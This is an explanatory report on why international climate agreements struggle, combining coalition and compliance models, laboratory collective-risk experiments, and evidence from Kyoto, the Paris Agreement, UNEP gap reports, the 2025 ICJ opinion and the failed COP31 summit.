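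Donors also have to fund the payments, and each would prefer that the others did. The FAO study models this problem for rich countries that pay poorer ones to conserve species. In its simulation with twenty donors, all twenty could sustain full cooperation only when the gain was 1.7 or less. When the gains were largest, up to about 1,823 on the same scale, no more than three donors could. The difficulty of filling the Cali Fund is consistent with this.

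Inequality can also affect who remains in a coalition as a danger grows. *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) models regions that differ in wealth and in exposure to warming. In its simulations, advanced economies formed the core of the coalition, while emerging and developing ones moved in and out. As the temperature rose, staying outside became more attractive, and the coalition shrank. The threat of a climate tipping point made every region somewhat more cautious, but it also strengthened free-riding, and the second effect was larger. If the model is right, governments should not count on growing danger to bring reluctant states in.

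### Deep and narrow, or broad and shallow

Members of the basic coalition care about each other's payoffs as much as their own, which makes membership expensive. They could agree to something less ambitious. Harstad represents this with a weight, w, that each member gives to the other members' interests. A weight of 1 is the basic model, and a weight of 0 means that each state considers only itself. A coalition then holds together if:

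m ≤ 1 + 2/w

The next table applies this to the ten states.

| Weight, w | Members | Restraint per member | Payoff inside | Payoff outside | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 12% |
| 1/2 | 5 | 3 | 15.5 | 19.5 | 20% |
| 1/4 | 9 | 3 | 23.5 | 27.5 | 36% |
| 2/9 | 10 | 3 | 25.5 | – | 40% |

Restraint per member stays at 3 because two effects cancel. A lower weight makes each member do less for any one partner, but each member has more partners to consider. The less demanding agreement therefore gains members without reducing each member's restraint, although even with all ten it achieves only 40% of what full cooperation would.

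Lowering the weight stops helping once everyone has joined. At a weight of 0.1, the ten members would capture only 19% of the possible gain. A broad design is also a poor choice if many states would join a demanding agreement anyway, because it reduces their effort and attracts few extra members. Harstad uses this to explain the change from Kyoto, under which only 37 countries took on binding cuts, to Paris, which nearly every country joined. By 2015, emerging economies had become important enough to be worth attracting, and some of Kyoto's original members no longer wanted binding cuts. The explanation is plausible, but it was fitted to the only two global climate agreements there have been, and Harstad himself says that two data points are too few.

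*A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) also supports looser agreements, which in its model attract more members and produce higher welfare overall, even though they end sooner. Membership grows over time when the model has a fixed end date, the opposite of what Cai and colleagues found. The two models make different assumptions about costs and damage, so theory alone does not settle whether a climate coalition will grow or shrink.

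States could also form several small, deep agreements. Most of the models allow only one coalition, a restriction Harstad considers unrealistic. In the ten-state example, three agreements of three states each would be stable and capture 36% of the possible gain, as much as a single shallow agreement among nine.

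## Why promises about distant harm are hard to keep

A state that has joined an agreement usually gains more by secretly breaking it than by openly leaving. In the ten-state example, a state that leaves an agreement among all ten earns 81.5 a year, while one that cheats earns 90.5 a year until the others notice.

### What slow detection does

Suppose all ten states have agreed to cooperate fully and each earns 50 a year. A cheater earns 90.5 until the others find out after L years, at which point cooperation ends for good and everyone earns 9.5. Let δ be the weight, between 0 and 1, that a state gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. Keeping the promise then pays when:

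δ^L ≥ (cheating − cooperating) / (cheating − breakdown)

With these payoffs, the right side is 40.5/81, or 0.5. A state therefore keeps its promise only if it gives the first year of punishment at least half as much weight as the current year. The table shows the minimum yearly weight this implies and the highest annual discount rate at which a state still complies.

| Years before discovery (L) | Lowest δ at which compliance pays | Highest annual discount rate |
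|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 5 | 0.87 | 15% |
| 10 | 0.93 | 7% |
| 30 | 0.98 | 2.3% |

Even a very impatient government will comply if other governments would detect cheating within a year. But if detection would take ten years, a government that discounts the future at 8% will cheat, even though the danger and the burden of restraint are the same.

Harstad models poor monitoring as a chance that a breach escapes notice altogether, and finds that better monitoring allows an agreement to require more. In the ten-state example, if the other states have a probability q of discovering a breach each year, δ must be at least 1/(1 + q). With a one-in-ten chance each year, δ must be at least 0.91. Discovery then takes ten years on average, but the threshold is slightly lower than the 0.93 for a fixed ten-year delay. The difference arises because the cheater might be caught early, which is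 a small argument for unpredictable inspections.

When a government sets a distant target, other states must wait a long time to find out whether it has kept its promise. If it promises in 2020 to reach some level of emissions by 2050, it cannot break that promise until 2050, however well other states monitor it. Interim targets shorten the wait, provided other states treat missing one as a breach.

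### Why ending cooperation is a weak threat

The formula assumes that the other states will end cooperation permanently, in which case each of the nine innocent states would lose 40.5 a year. They would do better to continue without the cheater and earn 41.5 each. But the cheater would then earn as much as a state that had openly left, so continuing without it would not punish it for cheating.

Even if cooperation collapsed, all ten states would gain by restarting it, and a government thinking of cheating can foresee this. Game theorists therefore ask whether an agreement is renegotiation-proof, meaning that the states punishing a cheater would not all prefer to call off the punishment. Under this stricter test, a large group may be unable to sustain full cooperation, no matter how patient its members are.

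A threat to suspend cooperation temporarily is more credible than a threat to end it permanently, but the suspension has to be long to deter cheating. If a state values each year's benefits at 95% of the previous year's (δ = 0.95), deterring ten years of hidden cheating takes a 22-year suspension. If other states are likely to resume cooperation sooner, the state gains more by cheating than by complying.

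In *Implications for climate-change policy of research on cooperation in social dilemmas*, a background paper for the World Bank, Irwin suggests two ways around this. One is to give cooperators some way to punish a defector without giving up their own cooperation, which makes the threat more credible. The other is to give the public better and faster information about who is cooperating, which reduces L.

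### Leaving the work to the next government

The analysis so far treats each state as a single decision-maker with a steady view of the future, but governments change and tend to care more about what happens while they are in office. If a government has a one-in-five chance of losing office each year and counts only the years in which it governs, its discount factor δ can be no higher than 0.8. In the ten-state example, it will then comply only if the others would discover a breach within three years.

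Turnover also helps explain why governments announce ambitious targets for dates long after they expect to leave office. Suppose each government counts costs and benefits during its own term in full, and later ones at 60%. A policy costs 10 in the term when a government carries it out and brings benefits of 15 after that term ends.

| | Cost as the present government sees it | Benefit as it sees it | Decision |
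|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 10 | 9 | No |
| Commit the next government to act | 6 | 9 | Yes |

The present government therefore sets a target for its successor. When the successor takes office, it is in the position shown in the first row, so it also prefers to pass the work on. Economists call this time inconsistency, which means that a plan looks best when someone makes it but not when the time comes to carry it out. Every government in the example sincerely wants the next one to act, but none adopts the policy, even though it is worth its cost if all terms count equally.

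States agreed on the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but its first emission caps covered 2008 to 2012, which left ample time for commitments to weaken. Canada found its cap costly and withdrew in 2011, near the end of that period.

Distant targets also have legitimate uses. A power station runs for decades, so its owners need to know the rules long before they replace it. A useful test of a government's commitment to a target is whether it accepts some of the burden itself, such as by building infrastructure or passing a law that takes effect during its own term.

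Investing early in clean energy can make a later promise to limit emissions easier to keep. In Harstad's model, a country with plenty of renewable energy gains less from breaking its emission cap, so the best agreement that countries will obey may require more investment in clean technology than would otherwise be worthwhile. However, a country that has invested heavily also has less reason to resume polluting when another country cheats, so its threat to do so is weaker. Where the main temptation is to skip the investment, Harstad finds that the best agreement may have to limit investment to keep that threat credible.

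### When investing weakens a country's position

Governments could avoid distant promises by making short agreements and renewing them often, but countries that had invested would then face tougher demands at each renewal. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

Suppose ten countries will soon negotiate a joint emission cap and share the burden equally. One of them could spend 10 on technology that would reduce the group's total cost of meeting the cap by 30, leaving the world 20 better off. But after the negotiations the investor would keep only a tenth of the saving, or 3, so it would lose 7 by investing. If the countries had set individual caps before the investment and fixed them for long enough, the investor would have kept all 30.

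Real negotiations show signs of this. Harstad quotes a 2008 New York Times report in which leaders seeking concessions argued that countries like Denmark had a built-in advantage because they already relied more on renewable energy. Denmark's early investment had become a reason to ask it for more.

Short-term agreements can leave every country worse off than no agreement. If governments expect the next round of talks to limit emissions anyway, they may see clean technology as less urgent and invest less in it than they would if they expected no deal. In Harstad's model, the harm from this lost investment can outweigh the benefit of lower emissions, especially when there are many countries and the technology is expensive and long-lasting. In that case, the countries would gain by ruling out short-term agreements in advance. But once they have invested, they all gain by negotiating one, so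 this is another case of time inconsistency.

Long agreements protect investors, but they fix the caps before anyone knows what they ought to be. Technology may improve faster than expected, or the damage may turn out worse. Harstad finds that agreements should be shorter when uncertainty is greater and longer when hold-up does more harm. Climate agreements have used fairly short periods. Kyoto's lasted five years and then eight, and Paris calls for new national plans every five years. As a period nears its end, investment falls again, so the final caps have to be tighter to sustain it.

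A compromise is to keep the old caps in force unless the parties agree on new ones. If these default caps are strict, a country that has failed to invest will badly need a new deal and will bargain from a weak position, so countries have a reason to invest in time. Once countries have invested, they can relax the caps to a sensible level. Governments would appear to be repeatedly making ambitious promises and then weakening them, but in the model this produces the best possible outcome, so a relaxed target does not prove that an agreement has failed. However, the scheme works only if governments believe that the strict caps will apply when talks break down, which is doubtful under treaties with no enforcement.

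### Saving together or losing everything

Theory shows what would make a promise worth keeping. To test whether people would then keep it, experimenters have used games in which a group must save enough to avoid a shared loss.

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) describes the best-known experiment, in which each player in a group of six received €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a joint account to pay for a newspaper advertisement about the climate. If the group's contributions reached €120 in total, the players kept whatever they had not contributed. If the group fell short, they lost that money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version of the game.

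A player who gave €2 every round would have €20 left if the group reached its target. If nobody gave anything, a player would end up with an average of €4 at 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. So for a player who cared only about money, giving an equal share to reach the target was clearly worthwhile only at 90% risk.

Most groups missed the target, and even at 90% risk only about half reached it, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that used the 90% version as its baseline. Every member of a failed group could have expected more money if all had given their share, so simple selfishness does not explain those failures. Each player had to guess what the others would do, and could hope that someone else would make up the shortfall.

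Communication seems to help with this kind of failure. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports a similar game with groups of three, seven and eleven, and found that even very limited communication could overcome inaction. Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, describe an earlier experiment in which an interim target, a smaller sum due by the middle of the game, modestly raised groups' chance of reaching the final target.

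### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Players in the Milinski game knew exactly how much they had to save. In most slow-building dangers, people know that a threshold may exist but not where it is. This matters because, as Barrett had shown in theory, if states know the threshold and crossing it would do great harm, the danger deters free-riding without any other penalty.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested the idea with 400 German students in groups of ten. Each player could buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Each chip bought paid every member of the group €0.05, but if the group bought too few, each member lost €15. Players first proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, neither of which was binding. They then chose once how many chips to buy.

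In half the groups, players knew they needed 150 chips, and 18 of these 20 groups avoided the loss. It made no difference whether they knew the size of the loss or only that it would be between €10 and €20. In the other half, a computerised wheel chose a threshold between 100 and 200 after the players had decided. All 20 of those groups lost. Sixteen had bought so few chips that they were certain to lose, and the other four had at least an 80% chance of losing.

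The reason is how much a single chip is worth to the player who buys it. With a known threshold of 150, a player who fails to buy the last chip needed saves €1 and loses about €15. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip reduces the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. With the usual €0.05 added, the chip is worth €0.20 to the buyer and €2 to the group, while an expensive chip costs €1. The players therefore face an ordinary free-rider problem.

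The same reasoning predicts that an expensive chip is worth its price to the buyer only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, compared five ranges, with ten groups in each.

| Possible threshold | Value of a further €1 chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided catastrophe for certain | Players who kept their pledge |
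|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 if it is the last one needed | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Success collapsed between the second and third rows, where the theory predicted it would. The six remaining groups in the second row still had at least a 30% chance of escaping. The first and last rows match the 2012 results exactly, so the second study probably reused those groups, and the two studies should not count as independent confirmation.

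Players in the 2012 experiment pledged more but contributed about half as much when the threshold was uncertain. With a known threshold, they proposed a group total of 152 chips on average, pledged 147 between them and bought 151. With an uncertain threshold, they proposed 166, pledged 158 and bought 77. Players facing large uncertainty said in follow-up questionnaires that they used proposals and pledges mainly to get others to contribute. When the threshold was known, pledges mostly signalled what players intended to do. Action can therefore fall short of pledges even when everyone understands the danger and is free to act.

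*Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports the same effect, though a weaker one. Every group succeeded when it knew the threshold, and uncertainty about the threshold generally hurt cooperation. It hurt most when players did not know how likely each possible threshold was, as is usually the case with a new danger.

Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether a warning could help a group that had started out uncertain. Their 240 participants, in groups of six, played ten rounds with \$40 each and lost 90% of their remaining money if their group missed a threshold. Some knew the threshold was \$120. The others knew only that it was between \$0 and \$240, and some of them unexpectedly received a narrower range after five rounds.

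| What players knew in the second half | Average group contribution | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of \$120 | \$119 | 90% |
| \$108–132 | \$124 | 61% |
| \$84–156 | \$109 | 38% |
| \$0–240 | \$101 | 42% |

The precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half. Its effect on the chance of avoiding catastrophe was not statistically significant, but with only ten groups in each version, the study could easily have missed a real effect. The vague warning had no measurable effect. Even with the precise warning, most groups contributed about \$120, which left roughly an even chance of disaster. Another \$2 or so from each player would have made them safe, but only two of the ten groups contributed enough.

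Uncertainty did less damage in the repeated games than in the one-shot games, where groups facing the widest range of possible thresholds almost never had a chance of escaping catastrophe. Repeated play let people see whether the others were keeping their word, as states can if monitoring is good. But the players received a free warning halfway through that was guaranteed to be accurate. A real warning might arrive too late to act on, since the surest way to locate a threshold is to get closer to it.

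### How far students resemble states

The working paper *How well do economic games model collective climate action?* (Martin, Timmons and Lunn, 2026) reviews 165 studies. Of these, 92 had only students as participants, while another 21 included people with a direct stake, such as climate policymakers or communities exposed to climate change.

The use of students as participants may matter less than it seems for the threshold result. Barrett and Dannenberg predicted from costs and benefits alone where cooperation would collapse, and it collapsed there. Governments with professional advisers can do that arithmetic at least as well as students. The level of cooperation is a less reliable guide to how governments would act. In theory, players with an uncertain threshold should have bought nothing, but they bought about 77 chips, many of them cheap. People often give more than self-interest requires,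 but a finance ministry may not.

Other features of the games probably make cooperation look easier than it is for states. Players usually start with equal wealth and no history of broken promises. Mokos (2024) found that people cooperated less in a climate game when they were also competing with one another, as states often are. Players who believed that the group could reach its goal contributed more, so a record of missed targets may make later targets harder to meet. More realistic conditions do not always reduce cooperation, however. Mokos also found that people cooperated more when they had earned their starting money.

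Martin and colleagues also point out that in most games people give money to a common fund, while much climate action means giving up something profitable. Many games end in a single catastrophe that either happens or does not, whereas warming does more damage with every fraction of a degree. Gradual harm could make states more likely to act, because they have some reason to do so whatever the threshold, or less likely, because there is never one last step that they plainly have to avoid. Two studies in the review compared behaviour in a game with donations towards carbon credits, and found that behaviour in the game may not predict donations well.

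How a group is divided can also affect cooperation. *Economic experiments support Ostrom's polycentric approach to mitigating climate change* compared groups of nine with groups split into three teams of three. Martin and colleagues report that local sub-goals led to more cooperation than a single global goal. States might likewise find it easier to keep promises to a few partners than to the whole world, although splitting a laboratory group does not create the rivalries that divide real regions.

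The greatest weakness of laboratory games for this question is how they handle time. A game usually lasts an hour or two, and the players who decide how much to contribute are the ones who suffer if the group fails. Wicker (2025), in *Threshold Public Good Games with Temporal Contribution Dynamics*, notes that the usual games also value late contributions as much as early ones, although early emission cuts do more for the climate. His own game, with 300 participants, gives early action more weight. A few of the studies that Martin and colleagues reviewed showed new players what earlier ones had done, and found that generosity or selfishness could pass from one set of players to the next. Those designs are closer to the position of a government that inherits a target, but they are still rare.

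## Climate pledges and the emissions that followed

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding caps on rich countries' emissions, with a penalty for exceeding them. The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets almost every country set its own target, with no penalty for missing it. Global emissions grew under both treaties, though more slowly after Paris.

### Kyoto's caps and their penalty

Kyoto caps limited countries' total emissions from 2008 to 2012 to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels. A country could meet its cap by cutting emissions at home, buying unused allowances from another capped country, or paying for projects that cut emissions in developing countries, which had no caps.

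Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that exceeded its emissions cap had to make up the excess in the next period, plus a further deduction as a penalty. As written, this rule was much tougher than anything in the Paris Agreement. But the penalty only tightened a country's next cap, so it could only affect countries that accepted one, and Kyoto could not make any country do so.

The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it, so it never had a binding cap. Canada ratified, but its emissions rose well above its cap. It gave notice of withdrawal in December 2011 and left a year later, before the final accounting for the first period. Japan and Russia stayed in the treaty but refused caps for the second period, from 2013 to 2020. The amendment containing the second-period caps entered into force on 31 December 2020, the day the period ended.

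Every country that stayed bound by its first-period cap met it, some by buying allowances or credits. This is weak evidence that the penalty worked, because industry in the former Soviet bloc had collapsed in the 1990s, before the caps applied, and left those countries with far more allowances than they needed. Kyoto's record therefore illustrates the warning from Downs and his colleagues that states can comply fully with a treaty that requires nothing new from some of them.

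### How the Paris Agreement works

Under the Paris Agreement, countries submit national climate plans every five years. Each new plan is supposed to go further than the last and reflect the country's "highest possible ambition", but the country decides what that means. It must take domestic measures aimed at reaching its target, but missing the target does not in itself breach the agreement.

Countries also choose how to express their targets. Some promise a level of total emissions, and others promise a cut relative to a forecast or to the size of their economy. A country that promises to cut emissions per unit of output by 40% while its economy doubles will emit 20% more. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) point out in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* that these differences make it hard to tell whether similar countries are promising similar sacrifices.

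Countries then report on their progress under the Paris Agreement, normally every two years. Outside experts review the reports, assess whether each country is achieving its target, and suggest improvements. Other governments can question the country in a session the agreement calls "facilitative". This process provides some real verification, but the reviewers have no power over a country that ignores them.

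Every five years, the parties also assess their combined progress in a global stocktake, which is meant to inform the next round of plans. They can conclude that the world is off track without naming the countries responsible. The next stocktake, due in 2028, may have to rely on older science because it is unclear when the UN's climate science panel will finish its next report, according to National Herald's *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030*.

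A committee of experts handles compliance, though it can only advise and help countries. It can open a case when a country fails to submit a plan or a required report, but not when a plan is weak or a country misses its target.

Many governments miss even the procedural deadlines. New plans with targets for 2035 were due in 2025, but only 60 parties, accounting for 63% of global emissions, had produced them by the end of September that year, according to IIASA's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. A year later, about a third of countries still had not.

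### The gap between pledges and goals

Each year, UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report* compares what countries are doing and promising with what the Paris goals require. Global emissions in 2025 were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes (gigatonnes, or Gt) of CO₂, according to the summary of the 2026 edition that Desdemona Despair reposted. This was about 0.1 Gt less than in 2024, but the estimate could be off by 5.5 Gt either way, so the drop does not show that emissions have peaked. Fossil-fuel emissions rose, but lower emissions from land use, partly due to fewer wildfires, offset the increase.

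Over the past decade, 63 countries together cut their emissions by 1.8 Gt, while 124 others raised theirs by 7.2 Gt. The table compares the latest pledges with two paths in UNEP's report. The last column applies UNEP's rounded percentages to the 2025 total.

| | Cut by 2030 | Cut by 2035 | Emissions in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries deliver their pledges in full | 5–8% | 11–15% | 50–52 Gt |
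| Path that keeps warming below 2°C | 11% | 24% | 44 Gt |
| Path with the lowest overshoot of 1.5°C | 18% | 45% | 32 Gt |

The rounded figures imply an ambition gap of about 17.5 to 20 Gt on the lowest-overshoot path. UNEP's estimate is slightly lower, at 16 Gt, and assumes that countries also deliver the pledges they made conditional on outside support. The gap to the path below 2°C is 6 Gt. A government can therefore make the same pledges look fairly close to the Paris goals or very far from them by choosing which goal to mention.

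UNEP also had to change its benchmark. The previous edition's 1.5°C path had deep cuts starting in 2020, and the gap to that path would now be 25 Gt. The new path starts in 2025 and allows warming to peak at 1.7–1.8°C, with about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. This change in benchmark makes the gap 9 Gt smaller without any additional pledged cuts. The new path also depends on removing about 320 Gt of CO₂ from the atmosphere this century.

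Delay has increased the annual cuts needed. The new path requires emissions to fall by 5.7% a year until 2035, but the pledges would cut them by only 1.2% to 1.6% a year. If emissions stayed flat until 2030, countries would then have to cut them by more than 11% a year to reach the same level by 2035.

### Why the implementation gap seemed to shrink

UNEP also estimates how much warming policies and pledges would lead to by the end of the century. Its *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) gives the figures for 2024 and 2025. The 2015 figures are from its *排出ギャップ報告書2025* (2025), a Japanese translation of the fuller summary.

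| Year of estimate | Warming under current policies | Warming if countries deliver their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Just under 4°C | 3–3.5°C |
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.5–2.8°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

Between 2025 and 2026, the difference between the last two columns fell from 0.3–0.5°C to 0.2°C. The pledge figure got worse, largely because UNEP stopped counting the American pledge, and the policy figure did not improve. Normally, the difference would shrink because governments strengthened their policies to match their promises.

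As a simplified example, suppose one country is on course to emit 5 Gt in 2035 but has pledged to emit 3 Gt. The other countries together are on course to emit 50 Gt and have pledged to emit 47 Gt. The goal requires a world total of 32 Gt. The first country then leaves the treaty, and analysts replace its pledge with the 5 Gt it is on course to emit.

| | Before it leaves | After it leaves |
|---|---|---|
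| Emissions under current policies | 55 Gt | 55 Gt |
| Emissions counted as pledged | 50 Gt | 52 Gt |
| Gap between policies and pledges | 5 Gt | 3 Gt |
| Gap between pledges and the goal | 18 Gt | 20 Gt |

If a country drops a pledge that it was going to miss by 2 Gt, the gap between policies and pledges shrinks by 2 Gt, and the gap between pledges and climate targets grows by the same amount. The real figure for the United States may be similar. In 2025, UNEP calculated that other countries would have to cut a further 2 Gt a year to offset the projected growth in American emissions, Jamaica Gleaner (2025) reported. Apart from the change in how it counted the United States, UNEP found little overall progress in bringing policies into line with pledges, according to Mail & Guardian.

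The American withdrawal and UNEP's upward revision of its estimates of past emissions both worsened the outlook, and the pledges that arrived after the 2025 edition made a negligible difference, according to Hindustan Times' *If current policies continue, warming could reach 2.8°C within this century* (2026).

If countries also met their long-term net-zero targets, UNEP expects warming of about 2.1°C. But many of those targets are for 2050 or later, including China's for 2060 and India's for 2070. Meeting the pledges would lower projected warming by only 0.2°C compared with current policies, while meeting the net-zero targets would lower it by another 0.5°C, so most of the promised improvement depends on future governments.

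### Does review make countries do more?

The Paris Agreement has no penalties, so it relies on governments caring what others think of their pledges and results. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this with a version of their earlier chip game, played by 195 German students in groups of five. Each player had five chips worth €0.10 and fifteen worth €1. As in the earlier game, each chip contributed paid every group member €0.05.

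If a group contributed 50 chips or fewer, every member lost €20. Each chip beyond 50 cut the chance of this loss by two percentage points, so contributing all 100 eliminated it. Each expensive chip beyond 50 was worth €0.45 to the player who contributed it and €2.25 to the whole group, so the players faced the same free-rider problem as in the earlier games with a very uncertain threshold.

As before, the players first set a group target and made individual pledges, none of them binding. This time they contributed in two stages, and everyone could see what the others had pledged and given. In three of the four versions, players also gave one another German school grades, either after the pledges, between the two stages of contributions, or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's earnings.

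In all four versions of Barrett and Dannenberg's game, groups on average pledged less than their target and contributed less than they had pledged. Reviews at the start or the end raised players' proposed targets by about 13 chips, from a base of 79. But contributions showed no statistically significant increase when the review came after the pledges or between the two stages.

The review at the end had the most promising result. Contributions were 19% higher than without a review, and the average chance of catastrophe was 62% instead of 84%. The increase in contributions narrowly missed the usual thresholds for statistical significance, and each version had only about ten groups, so it could be due to chance. A fall of 22 percentage points in the risk of catastrophe would be worth having, though Barrett and Dannenberg call the effect relatively small.

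The grades may explain why pledges and contributions diverged. Before anyone had contributed, players gave better grades to those who pledged more. Halfway through, only contributions affected the grades. At the end, among players who had contributed the same amount, those who had pledged more got worse grades. If governments react the same way, reviewing results may encourage cautious pledges as well as greater effort.

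Reviews also did little to stop determined free-riders. The 11 most successful groups had one free-rider in total in the first stage, while the six least successful averaged more than one per group. Transparency let players see whom they could trust, but when they saw that someone was giving little, they cut their own contributions in the second stage.

Players in the game had perfect information about one another and belonged to small groups, which should make review more effective than it is among the nearly 200 countries in the Paris Agreement. But the game ended after one cycle, whereas a government that performs badly under Paris has to face the same critics again, which could make review more effective there. In *Can the Paris Agreement deliver ambitious climate cooperation?*, Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021) also found that pledge and review failed to improve cooperation in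 the laboratory, though they suggest it can act as a safeguard. Starting with easier forms of cooperation did not build more trust either. Some other experiments have found larger benefits from pledge and review.

Outside the laboratory, public criticism may work best on the countries that need it least. Climate policy experts surveyed by Dannenberg and colleagues (2023) thought "naming and shaming" best suited to countries with good political institutions, strong domestic concern about the climate, and ambitious, credible commitments. The survey recorded opinions and did not measure what governments did, but the American case fits the experts' view, because criticism has little influence on a government that rejects the standard it is judged by. The US government asked UNEP to remove data on US emissions from the 2025 report, and UNEP refused. A year later, the US government declared that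 it "does not endorse or agree with" the report's analysis, according to Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026).

### How much Paris has achieved

The best evidence in the Paris Agreement's favour is the fall in expected warming. In 2015, UNEP expected the policies then in place to lead to just under 4°C of warming, compared with 2.8°C under current policies now. UNEP credits the agreement with a pivotal role in lowering projected emissions, because it sped up the adoption of renewable energy and encouraged net-zero pledges by governments and companies.

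Defenders of the Paris Agreement can also point to its membership. It obliges almost every country to produce a plan and report on it, while Kyoto's caps never applied to most of the world. After the United States left, delegates from 196 countries still attended the next climate summit, according to Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B*. Many of those countries might have rejected a treaty with penalties.

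The fall in expected warming does not measure the Paris Agreement's effect, however, because the 2015 figures were forecasts. Scripps News reports that renewable electricity capacity has since grown three times faster than forecasters expected, and solar power seven times faster. If forecasters had simply underestimated solar power, expected warming would have fallen as they corrected the mistake, even without a treaty. UNEP acknowledges that changes in method also explain part of the improvement between 2024 and 2025.

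Solar panels had been getting cheaper for years before 2015, helped by German subsidies and large-scale manufacturing in China. The Paris Agreement may have sped up the decline in prices by convincing investors that climate policy would tighten everywhere. But the countries that made solar power cheap also had domestic reasons for doing so, such as building an export industry.

Actual emissions are another rough test of the Paris Agreement's effect. They grew by about 1.7% a year between 1990 and the agreement, and by 0.8% a year since. If the old rate had continued, emissions in 2025 would have been about 5 Gt higher than they were. It is implausible that the agreement caused the entire difference, given cheaper renewables, the move from coal to gas in some countries, slower growth in China's heavy industry and the pandemic.

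Comparing members of the Paris Agreement with non-members cannot isolate its effect on emissions, because almost every country joined. The American exit does not isolate that effect either. US emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's, according to Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*, but all of that rise came before the withdrawal took effect in January 2026. The government that withdrew had also kept coal plants open, weakened fuel-efficiency standards and ended tax credits for wind and solar projects. Its opposition to climate policy explains both the exit and those decisions.

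The American case shows a limit of the Paris Agreement, because membership did not prevent those decisions. UNEP reviewed more than 220 climate policies and found that many had cut emissions. This doesn't show that the agreement worked, because governments might have adopted the policies without it.

The most direct test of the Paris agreement is whether its five-year cycle produces stronger pledges. The first round did reasonably well. Countries wrote those plans for the Paris conference, and UNEP's 2015 estimate of warming was at least half a degree lower with the pledges than without them. The latest round did much worse, barely changing the outlook. On this evidence, Paris probably lowered emissions somewhat, mostly by getting countries to make their first pledges and keeping attention on the goal. Nobody can say by how much, and it would be wrong to credit the agreement with the whole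 degree.

### What the International Court of Justice added

On 23 July 2025, the International Court of Justice issued a unanimous advisory opinion on what international law requires states to do about climate change. The UN General Assembly had asked for it after a campaign led by the Pacific island state of Vanuatu.

The court ruled that a country may not put whatever it likes in its Paris plan. The plan must reflect the country's highest possible ambition and be capable of contributing adequately to the 1.5°C goal. The country must also make a serious effort to carry it out. The court judges this effort by what the country can do and by its responsibility for past emissions, so it expects more of rich countries than of poor ones.

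The court also held that customary law obliges every state to prevent significant harm to the climate. This duty applies whether or not a state belongs to a climate treaty, so leaving the Paris Agreement does not end it. A state could breach the duty by failing to regulate emissions properly, and the court mentioned fossil-fuel production and subsidies as possible grounds. A state in breach must stop the breach, and may owe compensation if an injured state can show a sufficiently direct link between the breach and the damage.

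The advisory opinion brings weak pledges closer to being unlawful, but it does not add the penalty that the Paris Agreement lacks. Advisory opinions are not binding, and a state seeking compensation would still need a court with jurisdiction over the polluting country. It would also have to link its losses to that country's share of the greenhouse gases in the atmosphere. The opinion is likely to matter more in national courts, where judges can cite it and governments usually obey rulings.

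### The deadlock in Antalya

Sixteen months later, governments could not agree on a text that mentioned fossil fuels. COP31, that year's UN climate summit, ended in Antalya, Türkiye, on 22 November 2026, two days late and without an overall political agreement. The last summit to end without one was Copenhagen in 2009, according to Centrum.cz's *Klimatická konference COP31 ztroskotala. Shodu ve třech oblastech ale přece jen přinesla*.

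The proposed Antalya Pact reaffirmed the 1.5°C goal and acknowledged that the world would exceed it. Down To Earth's *COP31 ends with no major deal* reports that the pact also called for electricity to supply 35% of the energy consumers use by 2035, and for a large expansion of carbon capture. However, it left out the commitment countries had made in Dubai in 2023 to move away from fossil fuels. Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports that the European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others objected, and that the text had no standing because the summit works by consensus.

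Accounts differ on who was to blame. Sources in the Turkish presidency told Hürriyet Daily News (*COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*) that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier decisions, but the EU then objected over trade. The EU said it could not support a text that weakened earlier commitments and ignored the role of fossil fuels. Separate talks on cutting emissions also ended without a result. Saudi Arabia and Russia objected to the draft decision in those talks, according to a Delhi think tank quoted in Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026).

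The consensus rule usually favours the most reluctant governments, but this time more ambitious ones used it to refuse a weakened text. The EU argued that governments should not accept a poor outcome just to reach agreement. Their refusal prevented the adoption of a later text that omitted the Dubai commitment, but it did not make governments carry out that commitment.

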